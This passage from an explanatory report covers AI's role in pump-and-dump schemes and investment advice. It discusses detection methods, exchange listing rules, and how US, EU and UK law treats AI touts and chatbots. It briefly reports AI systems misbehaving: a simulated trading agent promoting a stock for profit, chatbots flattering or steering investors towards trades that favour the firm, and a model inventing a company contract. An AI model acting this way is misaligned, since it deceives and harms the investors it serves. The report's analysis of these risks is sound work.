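| BGE-M3, a neural network | 89% | 78% | 50 milliseconds |
| A GPT language model | 68% | 62% | 0.6 seconds |

The simplest detector is fast enough to check every message, and a slower one could then check its alerts. Language models were better at the next step, identifying the coin the organisers had chosen. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time, while matching words against a list of coins was never right, partly because some coin symbols, such as FOR and AT, are also ordinary words.

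GPT-4.1 took about two seconds to name the coin, and Gemini took 14. In the BVB pump described earlier, the price peaked after 18 seconds, so an alert from Gemini would have come just before the peak. The best-scoring version of the detector also used the five messages after the announcement, so a live system would have to wait for them.

An organiser could have a language model reword each announcement, but it would still have to tell members the coin, the exchange and the time. Disguised pumps need not give all three, and Hamrick and colleagues' data suggest that they are far more common, so a detector like PumpSense could miss most pumps.

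### Accounts that act together

Promoters who run many accounts sometimes post the same comment from all of them, as in the CTRL Group promotion. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) measures this as the share of pairs of posts about a stock that have nearly identical wording. Suppose 100 posts mention a stock in one day, and 40 are the same comment from one promoter's 40 accounts. Those 40 posts form 780 of the 4,950 possible pairs, for a score of about 16%. If a language model rewrote each comment in a different style, the score could fall almost to zero, even though the same promoter still ran all 40 accounts.

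AIMM combines this score with the number and tone of posts, signs of bots, and unusual trading. Its test is far too small to show whether the combination works. It covers 33 labelled days, only three of which count as manipulation, all from the 2021 surges in GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry shares. Neela could not get the original Reddit posts and used artificial data designed to match published descriptions of them.

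At its default threshold, AIMM missed all three cases. A lower threshold caught all three with no false alarms, but it was chosen using the same 33 days it was tested on. The paper reports that AIMM flagged GameStop 22 days before its peak, with scores above 0.55, but elsewhere gives 0.45 as the highest score that month.

Platforms and brokers can see which accounts share a device or an internet address, as most of the brokerage accounts in the CTRL Group case did, and this is better evidence of coordination than wording. Using a language model doesn't hide these links. To hide them, the organisers would have to pay for separate devices and connections.

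Timing is also hard to disguise, because a quick pump needs many people to buy at once. Among the events Moura and colleagues studied, the median message came 4.3 minutes before the price peak in suspected pumps and 14.5 minutes after it in the others, as one would expect if people in the second group were discussing a rise that had already happened. But the timings overlap heavily. Whatever cut-off a detector used, the share of messages sent before it would differ by at most 27 percentage points between the two groups. Timing probably helps even less with a ramp-and-dump, where the organisers can spread their messages over weeks.

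Price and volume data are useful no matter who wrote the posts, as in the Ostin case, but an alert comes only after unusual trading has begun. Mahrous and Di Pietro report that earlier detectors based on market data took tens of seconds or longer, which is too slow for many crypto pumps but fast enough for a ramp-and-dump. Genuine news can also make prices jump, and a fake trading platform produces no market data.

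### False alarms when pumps are rare

Only about one in 200 of the Telegram bursts was a suspected pump. A detector that caught 90% of suspected pumps and wrongly flagged 5% of other bursts would catch 42 of the 47, but it would also flag 488 of the 9,752 other bursts. Only 8% of its 530 alerts would be right. Even if it wrongly flagged just 1% of the other bursts, it would raise 98 false alarms, more than two for every suspected pump it caught.

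Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. A small team could easily review 530 alerts a year, or about ten a week, although many pumps would be over before anyone looked. An exchange that automatically stopped trading after each alert would interrupt nearly 500 harmless bursts of interest a year.

PumpSense's 71% precision applies to groups that exist to organise pumps, where about 1% of windows contained an announcement. If announcements were a hundred times rarer and the detector wrongly flagged the same share of harmless windows, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. It might do better in practice, since ordinary channels probably use phrases like "minutes left" less often.

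### Adverts, chat groups and AI accounts

Many schemes start with an advertisement, so the platform that sells it has the first chance to stop them. In some countries, Google and Meta check that financial advertisers are authorised before running their adverts. Better deepfakes don't help a scammer pass this check, because the platform is verifying the advertiser, not the video. But a scammer might still pass if the platform checks only that the advertiser is registered, as the shell companies in the Su case were.

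Text detectors are less useful once a victim joins a private chat. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, so it has to rely on users' reports and on how accounts behave. Organisers can reduce reports by removing members who object, as the Ostin promoters allegedly did.

Public Telegram groups are easier to find and close. In the PumpSense data, ten groups accounted for about 70% of the pumps, so closing a few could interrupt a lot of activity. Organisers can open new groups, but they have to rebuild their audience, which AI makes only somewhat easier. Account bans also worked well in Ren and colleagues' simulation.

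Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid fraud in their usage policies and publish reports on accounts they have banned. These reports can provide evidence that AI wrote the material, which court cases lack, but they are weaker evidence that bans protect investors. A banned user can open another account, or download a model and run it privately. Many of a scammer's requests, such as translating a friendly message about a share price, also look harmless on their own.

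### Warnings and limits from brokers

Brokers see their customers' orders, so they could warn someone who is about to put most of their savings into a tiny stock that has tripled in a week, even without knowing about the chat group that recommended it. On-the-spot warnings worked well in the Ontario trial, but they flagged every scam, whereas a broker's warnings would sometimes be wrong and customers might learn to ignore them.

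Brokers can also cancel orders, as one appears to have done with the unauthorised purchases in the Dreamland case. Blocking a purchase the customer wants to make is harder to justify, especially when most alerts are false. Blocking sales as well could trap customers who already hold the stock.

Brokers can do little for someone who sends money to a fake trading platform. The bank or crypto exchange that makes the transfer has the last chance to question it.

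### Listing rules for very small companies

Exchanges can keep some of the easiest targets off the market. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Social media ‘pump and dump’ fraudsters targeted tiny Nasdaq stocks*, nearly 200 small companies first sold shares to the public through initial public offerings (IPOs) on Nasdaq's small-company market in 2024 and 2025. A suspicious number of these stocks soared within days and then crashed. In September 2025 Nasdaq proposed a minimum IPO size of $15 million, or $25 million for companies based in China. The SEC approved new limits that December, and the rule for Chinese companies took effect in June 2026, according to Dunshee (2026).

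Very small IPOs have since become rare. Securities Law Blog's *Market Wrap-Up* counted 23 IPOs of $30 million or less in the last quarter of 2025 and five in the first quarter of 2026. The blog counted six in the second quarter. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who collects IPO data, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the rules had "all but eliminated" tiny offerings, at least for now.

The new rules may not fully explain the drop in small IPOs, which began before the SEC approved them. Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026) describes a slowdown across the whole US market, which it links to a fall in technology shares and war in the Middle East. Pumps could also continue even with fewer IPOs. Most of the companies admitted under the old rules are still listed, often at less than $1 a share, and the alleged Dreamland pump took place five months after the SEC approved the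 new limits.

Some targets are also large enough to meet the new minimum. Fitness Champs, a swimming instruction company in Singapore, raised exactly $15 million in September 2025. A shareholder's lawsuit alleges that a "Professor Davis" promoted the stock on WhatsApp through a "Diamond Investment Club", which predicted gains of 40% to 90%. The shares sold for $4 in the IPO, passed $100 on 19 September and ended that day at $7.20. Nasdaq halted trading the same day, too late to help people who had bought near the top. Four days later the price was $1.10.

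Nasdaq can also refuse to list a company because outsiders might manipulate its stock, under a rule described in Gunderson Dettmer's *Nasdaq Expands Discretion to Deny Initial Listings for Third-Party Manipulation Risks*. Nasdaq considers, among other factors, whether there are concerns about the integrity of the company's managers, major shareholders or advisers. A rejected company must announce the refusal within four business days and can appeal.

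Exchanges don't always act on the risks they find. In December 2026, Nasdaq agreed to pay $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to follow a listing rule when reviewing very small IPOs. The SEC said Nasdaq had information about "potential future manipulation", according to *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges* (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026). *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules* (Tommy, 2026) reports that Nasdaq approved all 55 applications it had rated as having a high chance of volatile trading, and that 51 of those companies went public.

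Nasdaq did not admit wrongdoing and said the dispute was about how much discretion the rule gave it. Volatile trading also does not prove manipulation. But Nasdaq had already identified these companies as risky, so a more accurate detector would have made little difference if Nasdaq still approved them all.

Stricter rules at one exchange could send companies to another. But NYSE American, an exchange for small companies, has also raised its listing standards, according to Dunshee, which should make switching harder.

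Removing companies that are already listed is more contentious. In July 2026 SEC staff approved a Nasdaq rule to delist companies whose listed shares are worth less than $5 million in total. Opponents asked the full commission to review the decision, which automatically put the rule on hold, and it had not taken effect by early August, according to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). Thomson Reuters describes an analysis in which 497 of the 983 companies that would have triggered the rule were never delisted during the period studied. Touts can also still promote a stock after it is delisted, as the spam campaigns for Pink Sheets stocks showed.

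## Which laws already apply to AI promotion and advice?

Most of the law on promoting investments predates language models, and it applies to a fraudulent pitch whether a person or an AI wrote it. The rules on advice are harder to apply to AI, because they usually depend on whether someone is recommending an investment to a particular person, and a general chatbot can do that even though nobody markets it as an adviser.

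### The person who runs the campaign

The main US rule against touts who lie is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It bans schemes to defraud, untrue statements of important facts, and half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. If an organiser sets up a language model to post about a stock, the organiser is almost certainly the maker of those posts, even if they never read them.

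Rule 10b-5 also requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Supreme Court held this for private lawsuits in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) and for SEC cases in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Suppose an organiser tells a model to write exciting posts about a small drone company, and the model invents a military contract. The organiser may not have known the contract was invented. But most US courts accept recklessness as scienter, and someone who publishes unchecked claims about a company while selling its shares has ignored an obvious danger of misleading investors.

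Scienter is harder to find when nobody wanted a promotion, as with the profit-seeking trading agent in Byrd's simulation. According to The Regulatory Review, law professor Tom Lin argues that securities law was designed for people with "discernable bad intentions" and struggles with software that has no culpable state of mind. This is a problem for agents like Byrd's, at least until staff notice the pattern and still leave the agent running. It matters much less for an ordinary tout, whose own intent is enough to show scienter.

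The SEC can partly avoid this problem because two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the offer and sale of securities, require only negligence. Careless supervision of an AI agent that misleads buyers might therefore be enough for liability. Most courts don't let investors bring their own claims under that section.

Section 17(b) of the same act requires anyone who publicises a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and the amount. A promoter who fails to do so breaks the law even if everything they say is true. The rule would cover the video host who secretly takes money from a mining company, but not an organiser who promotes shares she bought herself. It also would not usually cover a promoter paid by an ordinary shareholder.

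Rule 10b-5 only partly fills that gap. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A tout who writes "I'm holding this for years" while selling has lied. But if the tout accurately praises the company's revenue and sells that afternoon, the SEC has to show that the praise was a half-truth or part of a fraudulent scheme.

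EU law deals with this case more directly. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a person commits manipulation if they take a position in a security, voice an opinion about it in the media, and profit from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict. Spreading false information is also manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. This is easier to prove than scienter, so an organiser who never checked the model's claims would have a weaker defence than in the US. People who publish investment recommendations must also present them objectively and disclose their interests.

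Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. In both places, whether they apply depends on where the security trades, so they may not cover a stock that trades only in New York, even if the victims are in Munich or Leeds.

Britain also restricts who may promote investments. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may not invite or induce people to invest unless the FCA has authorised it, an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the promotion was false, which makes the rule useful against an AI-written post whose claims are vague or hard to check.

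Few ordinary touts have a good defence under these laws, but the organisers are hard to find. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief listed fraud that uses AI to dupe social media users among the types the agency's lawyers are watching for.

### Crypto tokens that are not securities

Rule 10b-5 and section 17(b) protect buyers of securities. Whether a crypto token counts as a security usually depends on a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), which requires an investment of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profit from other people's efforts. A token sold to finance a start-up may well meet that test, but a joke coin with no business behind it probably won't.

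The SEC now takes a narrow view of which crypto assets are securities. In February 2025 its staff said that typical meme coins, which are tokens inspired by jokes and internet trends, are not securities and that federal securities laws do not protect their buyers. In July 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said most crypto assets are not securities. In March 2026 the SEC issued an interpretation, joined by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that sorted crypto assets into categories and treated most as non-securities. A promoter can still create a security by selling such a token with promises of what they will do to make it valuable.

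Buyers of the other tokens are not entirely unprotected. The CFTC mainly regulates futures and similar contracts, but its Rule 180.1, modelled on Rule 10b-5, also bans fraud and manipulation in ordinary sales of commodities. Courts have treated cryptocurrencies as commodities, and the CFTC brought its first case over a crypto pump-and-dump in 2021. Prosecutors can also use the general law against wire fraud. The gap lies mostly in the duties that apply before anyone has proved a fraud:

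| Protection under US federal law | Buyer of a share | Buyer of a token that is not a security |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fraud | Rule 10b-5 | CFTC Rule 180.1 and wire fraud law |
| Disclosure of paid promotion | Section 17(b) | Only general consumer law, which the FTC enforces |
| Broker must recommend in the customer's best interest | Regulation Best Interest | No equivalent |
| Adviser owes a fiduciary duty | Investment Advisers Act | No equivalent if the advice covers only such tokens |

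A chatbot that recommends obscure tokens to beginners could therefore fall outside every US adviser rule, even though such tokens are easier to manipulate than most shares. Congress has tried to divide the market between the two agencies with a bill usually called the CLARITY Act. According to Amendment's summary, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, the bill would create registration rules for exchanges, brokers and dealers in "digital commodities" and address customer protection and fraud. It would also exempt some decentralised finance from certain requirements, so it might give less protection to someone who buys a pumped token on an exchange like PancakeSwap.

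The House passed the bill in July 2025, but it is not law. It lost a Senate vote on 15 September 2026, and *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes companies turning to the SEC and CFTC for answers Congress had not provided. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the bill was still pending in mid-November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

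The EU has closed much of this gap. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since December 2024, bans manipulation of crypto assets that are listed on a trading platform or are the subject of a listing application. It also requires authorisation for personal advice on crypto. The manipulation rules probably do not cover tokens that trade only on decentralised exchanges. In Britain, the financial promotion rules have covered most crypto since October 2023, but a market abuse regime for crypto does not start until October 2027.

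### A broker or adviser that uses a chatbot

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts. In the leading case, *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a firm with about 5,000 newsletter subscribers bought shares, recommended them for long-term investment, and sold them within days, after the price had risen. It did this six times in eight months. The Supreme Court held that the firm had to disclose the practice, and that the SEC did not need to prove intent to injure clients or actual loss.

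An adviser can't hand this duty to software. If a firm's chatbot tells a client to remortgage a house and buy one chipmaker's stock, the advice is the firm's. Under a 2019 SEC interpretation, the duty has two parts, care and loyalty. Care requires the firm to reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's interest, based on the client's goals and circumstances. A firm that had never checked how its chatbot responds to enthusiastic clients would struggle to show that it had such a belief.

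Brokers have a separate standard, Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020. When a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. The rule requires disclosure, reasonable care, and policies to address conflicts of interest and ensure compliance.

How the law treats a chatbot's message depends on whether it is a "recommendation". Regulators consider whether the message could reasonably be seen as a call to action and how closely it is tailored to the individual. Explaining what a bond is would be education. Telling a customer "Your account has little exposure to technology, so consider this fund" would probably be a recommendation, and a disclaimer saying "not investment advice" would not change that. FINRA reminded brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative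 AI as they do to any other technology.

The rule requires a broker to mitigate conflicts of interest that give its human staff ("natural persons") an incentive to put the firm or themselves ahead of a customer, such as a bonus for selling a particular fund. This requirement doesn't cover a chatbot that favours frequent trading because the broker earns more from it. The broker must still disclose or eliminate the conflict, and take care that each recommendation is in the customer's interest, but it need not measure and correct the chatbot's overall bias towards frequent trading.

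EU law is more explicit about software. Under MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, an investment firm must check that its advice is suitable for the client, and a regulation under MiFID II provides that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. British rules for authorised firms are similar. Since April 2026, British firms with the right permission can also offer "targeted support", which means suggestions suitable for a group of people with shared characteristics. A bank's chatbot could offer this to customers who can't afford full advice, but the bank would remain responsible for what the chatbot suggested.

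When a customer connects an outside AI agent to a brokerage account, a broker that only carries out the agent's orders has usually made no recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to the trades. On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC about this arrangement. Their letter, *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* (Foster and Sherman, 2026), covers investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. The developers have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", according to the passage quoted in *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster).

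The lawmakers also asked whether existing law is sufficient or Congress needs to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They wanted answers to 13 questions by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, the personal blog elmerdata.ai found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). The SEC may have answered privately, but that would not help brokers or customers who need to know the rules.

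### The SEC's abandoned rule on conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose rules on "predictive data analytics" for brokers and investment advisers, which would have directly addressed chatbots that favour the firm over the investor. A firm would have had to check whether any covered technology it used with investors put the firm's interest ahead of theirs, and if so, eliminate or neutralise the effect rather than just disclose it.

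A trading app that earns money on each order might test two versions of its assistant and keep the one that makes customers trade 20% more often. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to ask whether that version was serving customers or the app's revenue, and then remove any bias. Under the current rules, it could disclose how it makes money and focus on whether it could defend each recommendation. An assistant that only encouraged people to log in and look at rising stocks might make no recommendation at all, but the proposal covered investor interactions in general, so it would still have applied.

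The proposal's breadth was also its main weakness, because "covered technology" included any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts, guides or directs investment-related behaviour. Critics said this could include ordinary spreadsheets and financial calculators, and so require firms to document conflicts in tools that had never caused trouble. They also objected that the proposal treated investors as unable to understand a disclosure, unlike Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty. Uyeda (2023), one of the two commissioners who voted against it, said that conflicts at brokers and advisers had "already been thoroughly covered and very recently at that".

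Uyeda was right about conflicts that appear in a specific recommendation. His objection is less convincing for software that changes how often people trade without recommending anything, which supporters saw as the gap the rule would fill. A narrower rule, limited to systems that adapt to individual customers, could have filled that gap without covering spreadsheets.

The SEC withdrew its proposed rule for brokers and advisers on 12 June 2025, together with 13 other proposals. (Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use* (2025) puts the withdrawal in September, but the SEC's notice is from June.) The rule would not have covered ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini when the public used them directly, because it applied only to brokers and advisers.

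### The provider of a general AI assistant

A company that offers a general-purpose AI assistant owes clients a fiduciary duty only if it is an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports on securities (Greenberg Traurig, *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration*).

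A general assistant appears to fit this definition. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, so a monthly subscription could count even though it also covers uses unrelated to investing. In their 1987 guidance, staff said a person is in the business of advising if they give specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions. Popular assistants probably do so many times a day. The act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is incidental to their profession, but it has no similar exclusion for software companies.

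There are also good arguments that the provider of an AI assistant is not an investment adviser. The provider doesn't present its product as an adviser, charges nothing extra for investment questions, and may never know that a particular conversation took place. Congress wrote the definition with human professionals in mind, and a court might see the assistant as a tool that people use to inform themselves. The SEC has not settled the matter. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall) covers a February 2026 speech in which Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division responsible for advisers, asked whether an AI model would need to register as an adviser.

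Daly was discussing a more limited product, an AI agent trained on a fund's documents that would answer investors' questions in plain English. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that he acknowledged it was unclear how existing rules would classify and supervise such tools. He invited companies to propose pilots or seek no-action letters, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement. Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* describes a December 2025 speech in which he had already raised the question of whether AI output is marketing or advice. The classification of a general assistant is even less clear than that of a fund's own question-answering tool.

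#### Could a chatbot count as a publisher?

Even if a provider meets the definition, it might claim the act's exclusion for publishers of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after several criminal convictions, but kept selling investment newsletters. The Court let him continue because the newsletters were impersonal, contained disinterested commentary and circulated generally. It reasoned that Congress had meant to regulate people who give advice suited to a client's situation, and Lowe's subscribers all got the same text.

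In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* (2024), a federal court in New York applied this to a website with personalized features. Subscribers could link their portfolios and receive alerts and recommendations on the stocks they owned. According to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, the judge held that these features only filtered content any subscriber could find, and so did not make it individual advice. The judge also held that a publication does not need a fixed schedule, as long as it is sold on an open market and updated regularly.

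A subscription chatbot would probably meet the circulation test on that reading. It could also pass the disinterest test if its provider has no stake in what it recommends, although a tout's chatbot would not. Whether it is impersonal depends on the question:

- "How much debt does this company have?" Anyone could ask this and get much the same answer, so the reply resembles a reference book.
- "Which of the five stocks I own has the most debt?" The user's holdings select the companies, much as they did on Seeking Alpha.
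- "I'm 62 and need my $80,000 in three years. Should I move it all into this stock?" A useful reply has to take account of her age, savings and plans.

On the last question, the advice to the 62-year-old differs from Seeking Alpha's articles and ratings, which existed before a subscriber filtered them. The model wrote the advice for her when she asked, and no other subscriber could have found it by searching the site. This difference weakens the provider's best argument, which is that the model is the same for everyone and would give a similar reply to anyone who typed her words, so her circumstances could be just another filter. The argument is weaker still if the assistant remembers what she said about her finances last month.

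An older case, *SEC v. Park* (2000), supports the same conclusion. An online stock picker known as Tokyo Joe ran a paid website and also answered members individually by email. He argued that he was a publisher, but a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case at an early stage. Under the existing cases, *Lowe* should not protect a chatbot's advice on one person's circumstances, though it may protect many of the chatbot's other answers. No court appears to have ruled on this.

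A company whose AI agent can place trades has an even weaker claim to be a publisher. Katten notes that the judge distinguished Seeking Alpha from "auto-trading" services, whose operators communicated personally with subscribers and carried out trades for them. But a company that offers a general-purpose AI might reply that the customer, not the company, gave the agent access to the account and chose the agent's goal.

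An AI company that lost the exclusion would surely still make a free speech argument under the First Amendment. Three justices in *Lowe* thought Lowe was an adviser under the act but that the First Amendment prevented the government from banning his newsletters. Justice White, who wrote for them, distinguished a publisher like Lowe from a professional who knows a client's circumstances and exercises judgement on the client's behalf. A chatbot that knows the user's age and savings looks more like the professional.

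#### Advice and manipulation in Europe

EU law reaches a similar result with a clearer definition. MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument. The recommendation must present the transaction as suitable for the person or take account of their circumstances, and recommendations issued exclusively to the public don't count. Telling the 62-year-old to buy the stock would seem to qualify. A provider that gave such advice professionally as a regular business would need authorisation. The European Securities and Markets Authority warned the public in March 2025 that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised to give investment advice.

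Britain's definition is wider for unauthorised companies, because advice on the merits of a particular investment can count even if it isn't tailored to anyone. A general chatbot's best defence is probably the exclusion for news and information services whose main purpose is not to give such advice. The FCA has not treated general chatbots as regulated advisers.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not the provider is an adviser. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability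 or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An investment platform that instructed its chatbot to frighten pensioners into a risky fund could well break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to sycophancy, because the word "purposefully" suggests a deliberate technique. However, the European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training, including from human feedback, even if its developer did not intend it. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot's agreement, rather than the investor's own enthusiasm, had led to the decision. That would be difficult to show from one conversation, though the developer's tests might help.

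The AI Act's list of "high-risk" systems, which face stricter rules, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but not AI that recommends investments.

### The developer whose model someone else misuses

Suppose a scammer uses a commercial model to write to 10,000 people about a worthless stock. Under *Janus*, the scammer, not the developer, makes those statements. Investors also can't sue the developer under Rule 10b-5 for helping, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that the rule doesn't allow private claims for aiding and abetting. The SEC can bring such a case, but it has to show that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave substantial assistance.

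A developer that bans fraud in its terms and closes the accounts it catches would rarely meet that test. It would be much more likely to meet it if a regulator had identified a group of accounts running a pump-and-dump scheme and the developer had kept serving them. Knowing that some customers are scammers is probably not enough, since telephone companies and email providers know that too. The test is even harder to apply when a scammer has downloaded the model and runs it privately, because the developer can't see the conversations or stop them.

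The EU puts some duties on developers in advance. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation among those risks. The code focuses on manipulation on a large scale or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a developer could follow it carefully and still have a model that writes convincing messages for a $12 million stock fraud.

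## Does disclosure protect investors from AI touts and advisers?

Much of the law on promotion and advice lets a firm keep a conflict of interest as long as it discloses the conflict to the investor. In experiments, people who learn of a conflict usually correct for it too little, and a label showing that AI wrote a message barely changes how persuasive the message is. Disclosure protects investors more when they deal with lawful firms than with fraudsters, and much of that protection does not depend on investors reading the disclosure.

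### Four things to disclose

Suppose a broker's chatbot recommends a technology fund to a customer. The broker could reveal that the writer is software, that the fund's manager paid for the mention, that the broker earns more when customers buy this fund, or that the chatbot often gets fund charges wrong. Each fact addresses a different problem:

| What the investor learns | Problem it addresses | Who would have to comply |
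|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message | Mistaking software for a person | The AI's provider, or whoever publishes its output |
| Someone paid for the message | Mistaking an advertisement for an independent opinion | The promoter |
| The provider gains from the recommendation | Biased advice | The broker, adviser or AI company |
| How reliable the system is | Trusting its answers too much | The AI's provider, or the firm that offers it to customers |

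One disclosure can't replace another. A customer who learns only that the writer is software still doesn't know about the broker's extra earnings, and an AI with no conflict of interest can be badly wrong.

### Advice about jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest with six jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the design. The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for guessing its value more accurately. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew its value was between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

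Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one of the conflicted groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the advice disclosing the adviser's incentive.

| Adviser earned more if the guess was | Average advice | Difference from the true average of $18.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (disclosed) | $16.48 | −$1.68 |
| High (not disclosed) | $20.16 | +$2.00 |
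| High (disclosed) | $24.16 | +$6.00 |

Advisers also gave private estimates and were paid for their accuracy. Conflicted advisers suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed without disclosure, and over $7 more with it. Estimators who read the disclosure therefore had to take about $4 more off the advice just to do as well as those who had no warning, and they didn't take off enough. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisers earned more.

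The extra bias has two likely causes. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, or they may feel that misleading someone is fairer after a warning. The second explanation, called moral licensing, has stronger support. In a follow-up experiment, people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Another follow-up, on exaggeration, had mixed results. Some advisers became more biased after disclosure, while a smaller group held back.

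All of these advisers were people. A chatbot's bias comes from its training and instructions, so a disclosure on the screen does not necessarily increase that bias. Moral licensing could still affect the staff who write the instructions if they come to think a conflict is acceptable once customers have been told, but this is speculative.

Disclosure can also pressure clients to follow bad advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two prize draws, and some advisers gained only if the client chose the worse one. Among clients advised to choose the worse draw, 52% did so when the adviser did not disclose the conflict of interest, compared with 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt.

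This pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when clients chose in private, or when they had time to think. A person using a chatbot usually decides in private and has nobody to offend. The pressure is probably greater in a chat group run by a friendly "professor".

### How well the result holds up

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later replaced the jars with real house prices in Pittsburgh, and estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. Sah repeated that study and also found that disclosure made advisers more biased. The replication alone showed little or no effect on estimators, but when Sah combined it with the original study, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

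Other experiments are less discouraging. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Sah (2018) found that advisers in some settings gave less biased advice when they had to disclose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

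Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that disclosure tends to work in laboratories only when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. This objection is serious for AI advice, because a chatbot can favour its owner's fund without lying, by giving accurate reasons to buy it and leaving out the cheaper alternatives. On balance, the experiments give good reason to doubt that disclosure reliably helps clients, but weaker reason to think it usually harms them.

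A disclosure's wording and setting also affect how well it works. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) found that people discounted conflicted advice more when the adviser also had to reveal that the law required the disclosure. Without that statement, some may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion could also help, but only when people got both opinions at once and knew which adviser had the conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An investor who asks a second chatbot a week later would not meet these conditions.

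Disclosure can also put people off good advice. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines this effect, which it calls the disclosure penalty, in six experiments with 1,766 people. If a broker earns a commission on a cheap index fund that suits the customer, a warning about the commission could lead the customer to choose something worse.

### Labels on AI writing

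Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans one of four messages written by GPT-4o, each supporting a different policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

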